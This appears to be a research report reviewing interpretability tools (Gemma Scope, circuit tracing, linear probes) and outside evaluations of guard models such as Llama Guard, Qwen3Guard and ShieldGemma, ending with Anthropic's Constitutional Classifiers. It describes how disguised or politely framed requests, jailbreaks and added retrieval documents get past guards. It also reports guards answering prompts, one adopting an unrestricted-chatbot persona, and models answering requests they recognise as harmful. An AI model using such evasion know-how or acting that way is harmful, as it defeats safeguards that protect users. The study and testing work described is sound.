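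Training the Gemma Scope autoencoders took over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Storing the activity from a single place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, for 8 billion tokens, takes about 100 tebibytes. Training one autoencoder at full speed meant reading more than a gibibyte of this data per second.

Few university groups could pay to train a set of autoencoders like Gemma Scope. Most earlier studies of modern models covered a single layer, and some of the largest autoencoders, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, were for closed models, so outsiders could not easily build on them. Covering every layer matters because a model often spreads a computation over many of them. Using the finished tools is far cheaper because researchers can download a single autoencoder, and the licence allows almost any use with attribution.

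Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), published on 19 December, says the second release is, to the company's knowledge, the largest of its kind by an AI lab. Its better coverage of chat models may matter more for safety than its size, because refusals and jailbreaks happen in conversation. DeepMind had trained the first suite's chat autoencoders on ordinary documents formatted as conversations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) used real user prompts and Gemma's own replies for the second.

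The second release also includes tools that span several layers. Researchers can use one of these, the *cross-layer transcoder*, to trace a computation through the whole model. Its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and DeepMind provided cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

### How circuit tracing works

An autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how one feature affects another. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library that maps these effects in an *attribution graph*. Two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, its website for exploring features, where anyone can make a graph in a browser.

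The library relies on *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of an MLP from the MLP's input instead of reproducing the list it was given. It can therefore stand in for the MLP, doing roughly the same job through features that people can label. Tracing one answer takes five steps:

1. The library runs the model on a prompt and replaces each MLP with its transcoder. It adds a correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt, so the final answer stays the same.
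2. It freezes the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on the others. Each feature's direct effect on later features is then a simple multiplication.
3. It calculates these effects. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the strength of feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to $t$.
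4. It removes weak features and connections, because the full graph would be too big to read.
5. A researcher labels the remaining features, groups similar ones and tests the explanation by changing a feature's strength.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country with Mount Fuji is" with "Tokyo". A "Japan" feature with strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.0 to that answer, and a "capital city" feature with strength 3 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.9. If the graph also shows that "Mount Fuji" activated the "Japan" feature, the model probably worked in two steps, finding the country first and then its capital. The researcher can test this explanation by suppressing the "Japan" feature. If the model still answers "Tokyo", the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

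Anthropic says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. The corrections in the first step represent computation the transcoders didn't capture, and because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why the model connected one word with another. Each graph also covers only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that calculating a graph took seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

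At launch, Anthropic demonstrated the library on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope, a free release from a rival developer. The package's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, now also lists Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters, all sizes of Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. By 2026 the library could use transcoders that Meta researchers had trained, according to Neuronpedia.

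OpenAI has a smaller role in this area. Apart from gpt-oss, its main contribution is a set of *weight-sparse transformers*, models with most of their internal connections set to zero, so researchers have fewer connections to trace. Neuronpedia offers a viewer for them.

### What researchers have done with the tools

DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on why models hallucinate, how to uncover hidden knowledge in them, and how to train them to be safer. Several newer studies extend the tools or apply them to new questions.

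*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extended the method from text to images. The researchers trained their own transcoders for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, generated graphs for individual prompts and had human experts work out the final circuits. Outsiders can therefore train such tools for a fairly small model, even if they lack the resources to build a suite like DeepMind's. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a third-party library for building cross-layer transcoders, the type that DeepMind supplied only for its smallest models. Its funders include the German research ministry and several foundations.

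Interpretation is a bottleneck because an expert has to interpret every graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related features automatically, and Neuronpedia can display the results. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what further training changes inside a model, a question on DeepMind's list of open problems.

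*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is a good example of how the graphs can be used, although it comes from people close to the library: Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who had mentored its developers. They asked whether models plan words, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, before writing them. To count as a plan, a feature had to predict the word before the model wrote it and affect which word the model wrote. They found that planning emerged as models got larger. Detecting unstated plans would be useful for checking alignment, but a plan to deceive is much harder to recognise than a planned rhyme.

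Sparse autoencoders have also produced a few practical results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists earlier studies that used them to remove bias from a classifier, to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing a certain code pattern. It notes that each study examined a single example in detail, and that not all compared the method rigorously with simpler ones.

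The tools have clearly made more research possible, including some that outsiders could not have done without them. But most of these studies explain how models work or improve the tools. There is much less evidence that the tools have made a deployed model safer.

### Simpler probes and harmful intent

In 2025 DeepMind's own interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were better at a practical task than a much simpler method, the *linear probe*. A linear probe multiplies each entry in the model's list by a weight and adds the results to get a single score. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, so a probe can only detect something they have already thought of.

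Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used both methods to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. They expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. To test this, they kept two jailbreaks and several prompt sources out of training. They also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to put a dangerous instruction in capital letters without carrying it out.

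The linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one autoencoder feature did much worse. A probe using about 20 features could fit the training data but was still clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One reason was that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. When the team applied a linear probe to the autoencoder's approximation of the model's activity instead of the original activity, the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. Smith and colleagues also think "harmful intent" might not be a single concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not have a clear feature for it.

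The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of its features responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. The linear probe might otherwise have learned to treat questions as safe. Fixing the data may therefore have improved the probe's score, so the experiment somewhat understates what the autoencoder contributed.

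The probe result is also relevant to guard models because a probe reuses activity that the main model has already produced, so running it takes almost no extra computation, whereas ShieldGemma is a second model with at least 2 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues suggest using probes to monitor the most advanced models with little computation. However, this requires access to a model's internal activity. The near-perfect score also comes from one set of prompts, and the probe's false positive rate on ordinary traffic could still be too high.

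### The case for keeping autoencoders

Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that autoencoder probes sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison. They add that an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness. Reconstruction error is one of the main measures DeepMind reports for Gemma Scope.

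Anthropic researchers did find a slight advantage for autoencoder features in detecting biology-related misuse, where the telling details may be scattered through a prompt. But Smith and colleagues point out that in the tests for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, combining features from across a whole prompt in this way did not consistently beat a slightly more complex probe.

The best argument for autoencoders is that they can reveal problems nobody was looking for. When researchers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, a probe usually works better. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it could help when a model behaves strangely and nobody knows why. That situation is closer to the hardest part of alignment research, because a developer can't collect examples of a hidden goal it hasn't discovered. But this advantage is still largely unproven, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders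 Useful?* found that simpler methods could also uncover accidental patterns in data, like the question marks.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and their team gave lower priority to basic research on them. They also doubted that transcoders would transform the field, but their experiment didn't test attribution graphs, which are meant to explain an answer rather than classify thousands of prompts. Others were more optimistic about tracing. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) reports that Anthropic, DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint review of circuit research in August 2025.

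DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. Its autoencoders used a revised training technique, Matryoshka, which Smith and colleagues had described as a promising fix for some known flaws. The company's announcement mentions those flaws but not the comparison with probes. The researchers were more open in their own post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which says they had given this research lower priority but hoped others would find the tools useful. Their new list of open problems includes finding tasks for comparing autoencoders with simple methods. Inviting outsiders to run tests that the tools might fail suggests that DeepMind did not release them only for publicity.

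### Open models only

Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer cover only open-weight models. Outsiders can't use them on Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, because both methods need access to a model's internal activity. Outsiders also can't simply reuse an autoencoder from one model on another, since each model represents concepts differently. Only the companies, or people they give access to, can build such tools for the closed models and check the results.

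Research on open models may still reveal mechanisms that larger models share. Some uses don't require tools for the larger model. Smith and colleagues point out that a researcher can use Gemma and its autoencoders to look for faults in a dataset before training a bigger model on it.

DeepMind says it covered the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model because some behaviours appear only in large models. By the same reasoning, the much more capable closed models may have behaviours that no Gemma model shows.

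## What outside tests of guard models found

The companies that built the guards ran most of the tests described so far. The guards usually scored lower when outside researchers tested them. The outside results also disagree with each other, often because the researchers differed in how they chose the prompts, labelled them or ran the guards.

### Ten guards on old and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten downloadable guards from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections: 800 harmful requests or jailbreaks, and 500 ordinary messages to a chatbot. Young wrote the other 145 and counted 135 of them as requests that a guard should flag. Most of the new prompts present the request as part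 of respectable work, such as a thesis or a company's security review.

| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Errors on harmless prompts | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.9% | 34.3% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
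| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 4.1% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, and also the largest drop on the new prompts, 57.2 points.

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in 2025, in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), it labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial and names the type of harm. Deployers can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). A second variant checks an answer token by token, so a system could stop the answer midway. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims the best result on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. The report's average scores for Chinese and other languages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. This makes the guard look better than it would in use, because a deployer has to pick a mode in advance.

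### Why the scores fell

One explanation is *benchmark contamination*, meaning a model saw the test items during training, so its score partly measures memory. Some of the public jailbreaks in Young's test date from 2022 and 2023, so Alibaba could easily have trained on them, even by accident. Alibaba hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't check. Young considers contamination possible but says the study can't prove it.

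A guard could also do worse on the new prompts even if its training data contained no test items. Public jailbreaks tend to be blatant, and a guard trained on many of them may learn to detect their typical wording, which the new prompts avoid.

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. Accuracy depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, $h$:

$$\text{accuracy} = h \times \text{recall} + (1-h) \times (1-\text{false positive rate})$$

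About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B rarely flags anything, so it does well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones. If its recall and false positive rate were the same on both sets, its accuracy would still fall from 51% to 27%, which is nearly all of the drop that Young measured. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation gives a drop of only 3 points, so its result needs another explanation.

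The labels may explain much of this. In one new prompt, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young counted nearly all prompts of these kinds as harmful, but a guard that passes them is arguably right, and most guards have no rule against asking for a refund. Young reports very high agreement between annotators on the new prompts (0.89, where 1 is perfect) but doesn't say who the annotators were or how the test counted the label "controversial", which would suit many of these prompts.

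*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) gives some evidence against contamination as the main cause. The test included newly written prompts and kept only plainly harmful or plainly harmless ones. The best specialised guards caught 93% to 96% of the harmful requests, and they should have caught fewer if guards depended mainly on memorised prompts. But about 40% of the harmful prompts came from existing datasets, and the result for the best guards doesn't rule out contamination in others.

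The new set also has only 145 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. A single author devised them and expected them to be difficult. The results are good evidence that Qwen3Guard often passes questionable requests when they are politely worded, but much weaker evidence of how often it would miss plainly harmful requests it had never seen.

### The guard that lost only 6.5 points

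Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy dropped by only 6.5 points, but it was right on only 56.2% of the public prompts to begin with. Random guessing would score about 50% on both sets, with no drop at all. The figures therefore don't support Young's suggestion that Granite Guardian 3.2 may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new kinds of attack are likely.

The test also had a problem reading Granite Guardian 3.2's answers. Young reports that the model flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and passed 12.5%. For the remaining 38%, the test software apparently couldn't find a usable label in the output.

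In 11.1% of its responses, Granite Guardian 3.2 answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of labeling it. When a prompt asked for an example of fake news for a journalism class, the guard wrote an article claiming that coffee makes people immortal. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard answered the prompt in 13.6% of its responses, and once took on the persona of an unrestricted chatbot. Young found these cases by automatically searching for long, conversational outputs and checked only a sample by hand. Some of the answers were harmless, such as an explanation of how a bank verifies payments.

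Young warns that this failure turns a defensive tool into a source of harmful text. The danger is probably small in an ordinary product, where software reads the guard's output and the user never sees it. A deployer who uses Granite Guardian's probability score could ignore the text. The more practical risk is that the software finds no label and lets the message through by default, so deployers should have it block or recheck the message.

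Young also ran five of the guards with seven different prompt templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% with a generic template to 69.3% with one written for a Meta model. The ShieldGemma result is consistent with Google's warning that its guards are sensitive to wording.

### Specialised guards and general models

Instead of using a guard model, a deployer could ask a general model whether each message is harmful. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris research centre, has been involved in two comparisons of these options, which had different results.

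*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, July 2025) tested misuse detection with 990 plainly worded prompts, from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. Averaged over 11 categories, GPT-4 flagged about 85% of the plainly worded harmful prompts and Llama Guard 4 flagged about 63%. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 10.1% for Lakera Guard and 18.9% for NVIDIA's NeMo, both specialised products.

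The "bitter lesson" of the title is an old observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that it applies to detecting misuse too. Their choice of products makes the case look stronger than it is. One of the worst performers, Meta's Prompt Guard, flagged almost none of the plainly worded requests, but Meta built it to find attempts to override a model's instructions. The comparison also left out Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 4 beat all the general models at flagging requests for expert advice, a category that its policy covers explicitly, while the general models were asked only whether the prompt was harmful.

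The second comparison, a June 2026 test by Waibl and colleagues, covered 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised guards and the best general models caught about the same share of ordinary harmful content, but the guards typically ran about five times faster. In an earlier version of the abstract, the best systems had false positive rates of 2% or less and the guards were about ten times cheaper. According to the later version, cost depends more on how a deployer runs the system than on whether it is a guard or a general model.

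The two studies used different prompts, so they don't show how much guards improved in a year. But the 2026 results are better evidence for someone choosing a guard now, and they make a specialised guard a sensible default for a busy service. In these and the other outside tests, guards were generally less reliable on deliberately disguised requests than on plain ones.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer requests that they recognise as harmful when asked to judge them separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large for more than half. A separate check could therefore help even if the same model performs it.

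### GuardBench and IBM's ranking

*GuardBench* (2024), an earlier comparison by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, used 40 datasets, including new sets of prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. It reports that a general model of similar size was competitive with the specialised guards.

The first paper came out before IBM's guards, but a public leaderboard in 2025 included them. IBM Research reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The top four scored 85% or 86%, compared with 82% for the best guard from NVIDIA or Meta, the only other companies in the top ten. IBM had trained its guards only in English, so their results in the other languages were better than one might expect.

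IBM's article doesn't name the measure behind these percentages. IBM says 35 of the 40 datasets already existed, so contamination could have raised any guard's score. Still, Granite Guardian 3.2 came third on this leaderboard, while its accuracy in Young's test was little better than chance. Such a large difference most likely comes from how Young ran the guard or read its output. Deployers should therefore check that a guard returns usable labels in their own software before comparing its accuracy with published figures.

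### Verdicts that change when documents are added

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the documents that retrieval-augmented generation adds to a user's question affect a guard's verdict. The researchers had three versions of Llama Guard judge each of 6,795 harmful questions with and without five related Wikipedia passages. They did the same with two of OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, using Llama Guard's prompt.

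The passages were harmless and the questions stayed the same, so the verdicts should have too. On average, 10.9% of them changed, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24% of its verdicts changing, about 90% of them for the worse. The net effect on recall is

$$24\% \times (0.9 - 0.1) \approx 19 \text{ points}$$

because the few corrections make up for only a small part of the new misses.

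With added passages, the guards changed their verdicts on an average of 8.4% of answers. She and colleagues labelled 150 of those changes by hand and judged 64% to be for the worse. A single passage caused much of the effect, and adding more made only a modest difference. Even passages chosen at random changed some verdicts. Telling the guards about the added context, or having the gpt-oss models reason for longer, helped only slightly.

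A deployer can partly avoid this problem by having the guard check the user's question before the software adds any documents, and by leaving the documents out when the guard checks the answer. The guard then can't catch harmful text in the documents themselves, which would need a separate check.

She and colleagues didn't test Granite Guardian, although IBM designed it partly for systems of this kind.

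### Following a deployer's own policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well gpt-oss-safeguard and other models apply a deployer's own policy. The test used 1,000 long conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The researchers come from the University of Melbourne and ByteDance, which makes general models but had no guard model in the test.

At the first level, a policy has about 16 separate rules. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. For example, the homework company might forbid the chatbot to write a pupil's essay, but let it write a sample essay if a teacher asks for one, as long as it adds a warning label. The third level rewrites the policy with invented concepts that a model can learn only from the policy text. To be correct, a model must list exactly the rules that the conversation broke,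 usually five to seven.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

The results in the first column are less alarming than they look. If errors are independent, a model that judges each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time would get all 16 right only about 37% of the time. A deployer who only needs to know whether to block a message can accept a few mistakes in the list.

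The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% matters more. When Zhang and colleagues gave the larger OpenAI guard one rule at a time, along with any related exceptions, its score rose back to 42.3%. It therefore seems able to interpret most rules but has trouble working through a long policy. Checking rules individually fixes much of this but requires dozens of calls per conversation. OpenAI recommends much shorter policies than these, and the homework company's single rule about essays would be easier to apply. The three other guards in the test did worse than OpenAI's, even when given one rule at a time.

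Even the general models made simple mistakes. A common one was matching a keyword without checking who had said it, so the models treated a chatbot that quoted or rejected a harmful claim as if it had made the claim.

Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed, but when a correct answer depends on 16 or more labels, a few wrong labels could noticeably lower every model's score.

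### Checking a model's reasoning

A reasoning model's written reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when its final answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues had four reasoning models respond to English and Chinese prompts for the August 2026 benchmark TRACE, then tested 18 guards on the prompts, the reasoning and the answers.

The guards' F1 scores averaged 0.76 on prompts, 0.71 on answers and 0.66 on reasoning. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard 8B did best on reasoning, with 0.84, while Llama Guard 4 scored 0.51 and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 0.59. WildGuard scored 0.86 on prompts but only 0.60 on reasoning, so a guard's prompt score can be misleading. Low reasoning scores matter most for products that show users the reasoning. If a product hides it, the deployer can concentrate on checking the answer.

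Only three of the guards explain their verdicts, and they were poor at identifying the words that justified those verdicts. The best overlap with the correct passages was 0.15, on the same 0-to-1 scale as F1. A moderator who used these explanations to find the harmful part of a long text would often look in the wrong place.

Most of the labels came from a majority vote of three Chinese language models, one of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Most of the top guards are also built on Qwen models, so similar labelling tendencies might have raised their scores. One guard, Alibaba's Octopus, is known to have trained on the collection that supplied the unsafe prompts, but it ranked only eleventh on prompts, so the overlap can't have helped it much.

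TRACE also contradicts one of Young's conclusions. In Young's test, the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 scored higher than the larger ones, and Young suggested that small guards may handle new material better. On TRACE, the larger versions scored clearly higher. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 did better in Young's test mainly because it flagged far more prompts of all kinds, including 36% of the harmless ones, which helps the score when two thirds of the prompts are harmful.

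### The tests side by side

| Test | Date | Versions tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench leaderboard, as reported by IBM Research | 2025 | Granite Guardian 3.0 8B, 3.1 8B, 3.2 5B and others | IBM's best guards 86%, best rival 82% |
| Mariaccia and colleagues | July 2025 | Llama Guard 4 12B, five other specialised systems, general models including GPT-4 | Plain harmful prompts flagged: Llama Guard 4 63%, GPT-4 85% |
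| She and colleagues | October 2025 | Llama Guard 2 8B, 3 8B and 4 12B; gpt-oss 20B and 120B | Added documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on questions and 8.4% on answers |
| Young | November 2025 | Llama Guard 3 1B and 8B, ShieldGemma 2B and 9B, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and 3.3 8B, Qwen3Guard 8B, three others | Qwen3Guard best at 85.3%, but 33.8% on new prompts |
| Waibl and colleagues | June 2026 | 33 systems, including Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma 2B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best guards and best general models both caught 93% to 96% |
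| Zhang and colleagues | June 2026 | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 120B, three other guards, ten general models | Best exact match on separate rules: 58.1%, by Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | August 2026 | 18 guards, including Llama Guard 1 to 4, ShieldGemma 2B and 9B, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Average F1: prompts 0.76, answers 0.71, reasoning 0.66 |

### Languages, rules and agents that the tests hardly cover

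Most of this evidence is about English. On TRACE, 17 of the 18 guards had higher F1 scores for Chinese prompts than for English ones, though part of the difference may come from the share of unsafe text in each language. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which supports eight languages but not Chinese. It scored 0.57 in Chinese and 0.69 in English.

There is even less evidence on dialects. *SalamahBench* uses Qwen3Guard in a safety evaluation of Arabic language models that distinguishes between dialects. But none of the tests in the table compares a guard's accuracy across dialects, so a deployer would have to check this on its own users' messages.

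Some gaps come from the rules that guard models apply. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset unrelated to the PolyGuard guard model, includes questions and conversations that test 27 rules based on the EU's AI Act. Llama Guard 2 had an average F1 of 0.48, and Amazon's hosted Bedrock Guardrail had 0.28. The smallest Llama Guard 3 scored close to its average of 0.50 on every rule, the same as a coin toss would if half the examples broke each rule. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* reports that models in Llama Guard 4's size class and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B missed up to 75% of unsafe content, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 84%. The benchmark's categories include profanity, which Llama Guard's standard policy doesn't prohibit, so some of those misses may reflect a different policy.

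Young and the first CeSIA comparison used only single messages. SafePyramid's conversations average about 13 turns, but its policies are so demanding that the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the policies. Outside tests have therefore barely measured how guard models respond to a pupil who slowly works towards a forbidden request over an hour.

A guard that judges text may also fail to recognise a dangerous action by an agent. The developers of SingGuard-NSFA, a set of guards for agents, list 185 kinds of risk, including misuse of tools and leaks of sensitive data. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that adding their classifiers to Llama Guard 3 raised its F1 on requests involving these risks by 17.6 points. This suggests that Llama Guard 3 misses many such requests, but the figure comes from SingGuard-NSFA's own developers. None of the outside tests in the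 table measures whether a guard stops an agent from taking a harmful action.

### How often guards block harmless requests

Outside estimates of false positive rates range from about 2% to more than a third. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, if 1% of a chatbot's messages were harmful, only about 9% of the guard's flags would be correct. PolyGuard 8B, the best guard for prompts on TRACE, wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless prompts, and YuFeng-XGuard wrongly flagged about 15% of harmless answers.

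The best systems in the test by Waibl and colleagues did much better, with false positive rates of 2% or less. With 95% recall, about a third of their flags on the same traffic would be correct. But the researchers deliberately left out borderline prompts, which real users often send, so the false positive rate in deployment would probably be higher.

The same guard can look lax in one test and overcautious in another. ShieldGemma 9B flagged only 32% of Young's harmful prompts and made errors on 4% of the harmless ones. On TRACE, it wrongly flagged harmless text far more often than it missed harmful text. The two tests used different prompts and may have given the guard different instructions, and ShieldGemma's results depend heavily on both.

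## Whether open guard models reduce catastrophic risk

Most harms on a guard model's list affect one person or a small group, but help with a biological or chemical weapon could contribute to mass casualties, so it is a good case for judging whether open guards reduce catastrophic risk.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot adds much to this danger only if it gives a non-expert accurate, detailed answers to the vast majority of the questions in a long technical project. Non-experts can't check the answers themselves, so occasional or unreliable help is of limited use. By this reasoning, a guard can be valuable even if it misses some messages, as long as it keeps the user from getting a long run of useful answers.

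### Which guards name these weapons

| Guard | Relevant part of the standard policy | Names chemical or biological weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 | "Indiscriminate weapons" | Yes, with radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons |
| ShieldGemma | "Dangerous content", with firearms, explosives, terrorism and suicide as examples | No |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | General harm, violence, unethical behaviour | No |
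| gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral | None, because the deployer writes the policy | Only if the deployer adds them |

The first Llama Guard had a category for guns and illegal weapons. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documentation shows a broader category, indiscriminate weapons, in place by version 2. In version 4, it covers text that enables, encourages or endorses the creation of these weapons. The guard applies the category even more broadly in practice. In Meta's example of how to run it, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the guard classifies the request under indiscriminate weapons. A guard could therefore score well in this category largely by catching blunt questions about ordinary bombs.

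A guard may still catch requests about weapons that its policy doesn't list. The rule in Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation covers anything that harms oneself or others, with firearms and explosives only as examples. The general "harm" category that Padhi and colleagues gave Granite Guardian is just as broad. Deployers can also write their own rule for either guard, though a good rule has to distinguish dangerous biology from textbook biology.

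The makers' published scores provide little evidence of recall on these weapons. Meta reports 69% for Llama Guard 4 in English, but this average weights 13 hazards equally. It would be 69% if the guard missed every violation involving weapons and averaged about 75% on the other hazards, or if it caught every violation involving weapons and averaged 66% on the others. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian have no separate category for these weapons, so even a full set of scores by category would not show their recall on them.

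Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a separate figure for weapons, but it measures the reduction in violations rather than the guard's recall. Using Llama Guard 3 to check both prompts and answers reduced Llama 3 405B's violations by 0% for indiscriminate weapons, compared with 59% to 100% in the twelve other categories. Llama 3 had probably already refused all the weapons prompts, so there were no violations for the guard to prevent. A guard that did well in every other category is unlikely to have missed every violation in this one.

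In the same test, running every category at once roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless English requests. Deployers can switch on only some of Llama Guard 3's categories, so a company worried mainly about weapons could avoid many of those refusals.

Outside tests don't necessarily fill the gap. Young, for example, sorted prompts mainly by the type of attack, such as a request that poses as research, so the results don't show how the ten guards handle a particular weapon. To be reasonably confident that a guard's recall on these weapons is above 99%, a tester would need to try about 300 varied requests and find no misses. Experts would have to write and label the requests. Publishing them could spread dangerous information, but a maker could publish the score and keep the requests private.

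### How Anthropic turns written rules into a classifier

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers specifically to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike Petri and Bloom, they remain closed, and Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for security reasons. They describe the general method in four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a *constitution*, which here means a list of what to block and what to allow. Explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, is on the allowed list.
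2. A language model without training to refuse writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any refusals that slip in.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known types of jailbreak. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole collection.

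The allowed list reduces false alarms. Without it, a classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemicals as dangerous and flag harmless questions from the homework company's chemistry pupils.

To change a rule, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new data and retrains. That is slower than editing Llama Guard's prompt but much faster than paying people to label thousands of new examples.

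The original system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so the system can cut an answer off partway through. Software can't take back words that a user has already read. Late in training, the team therefore set the classifier's prediction at each point to the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

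Here $z_\tau$ is the raw score at token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the predictions are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Under this rule, one mistaken high score keeps the prediction high for the rest of a harmless answer, so the classifier learns to raise its score only when it is confident.

### What the classifiers block, and at what cost

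Sharma and colleagues tested two main systems, with very different drawbacks. The first was a prototype covering all four types of weapon. They invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no participant's report answered all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

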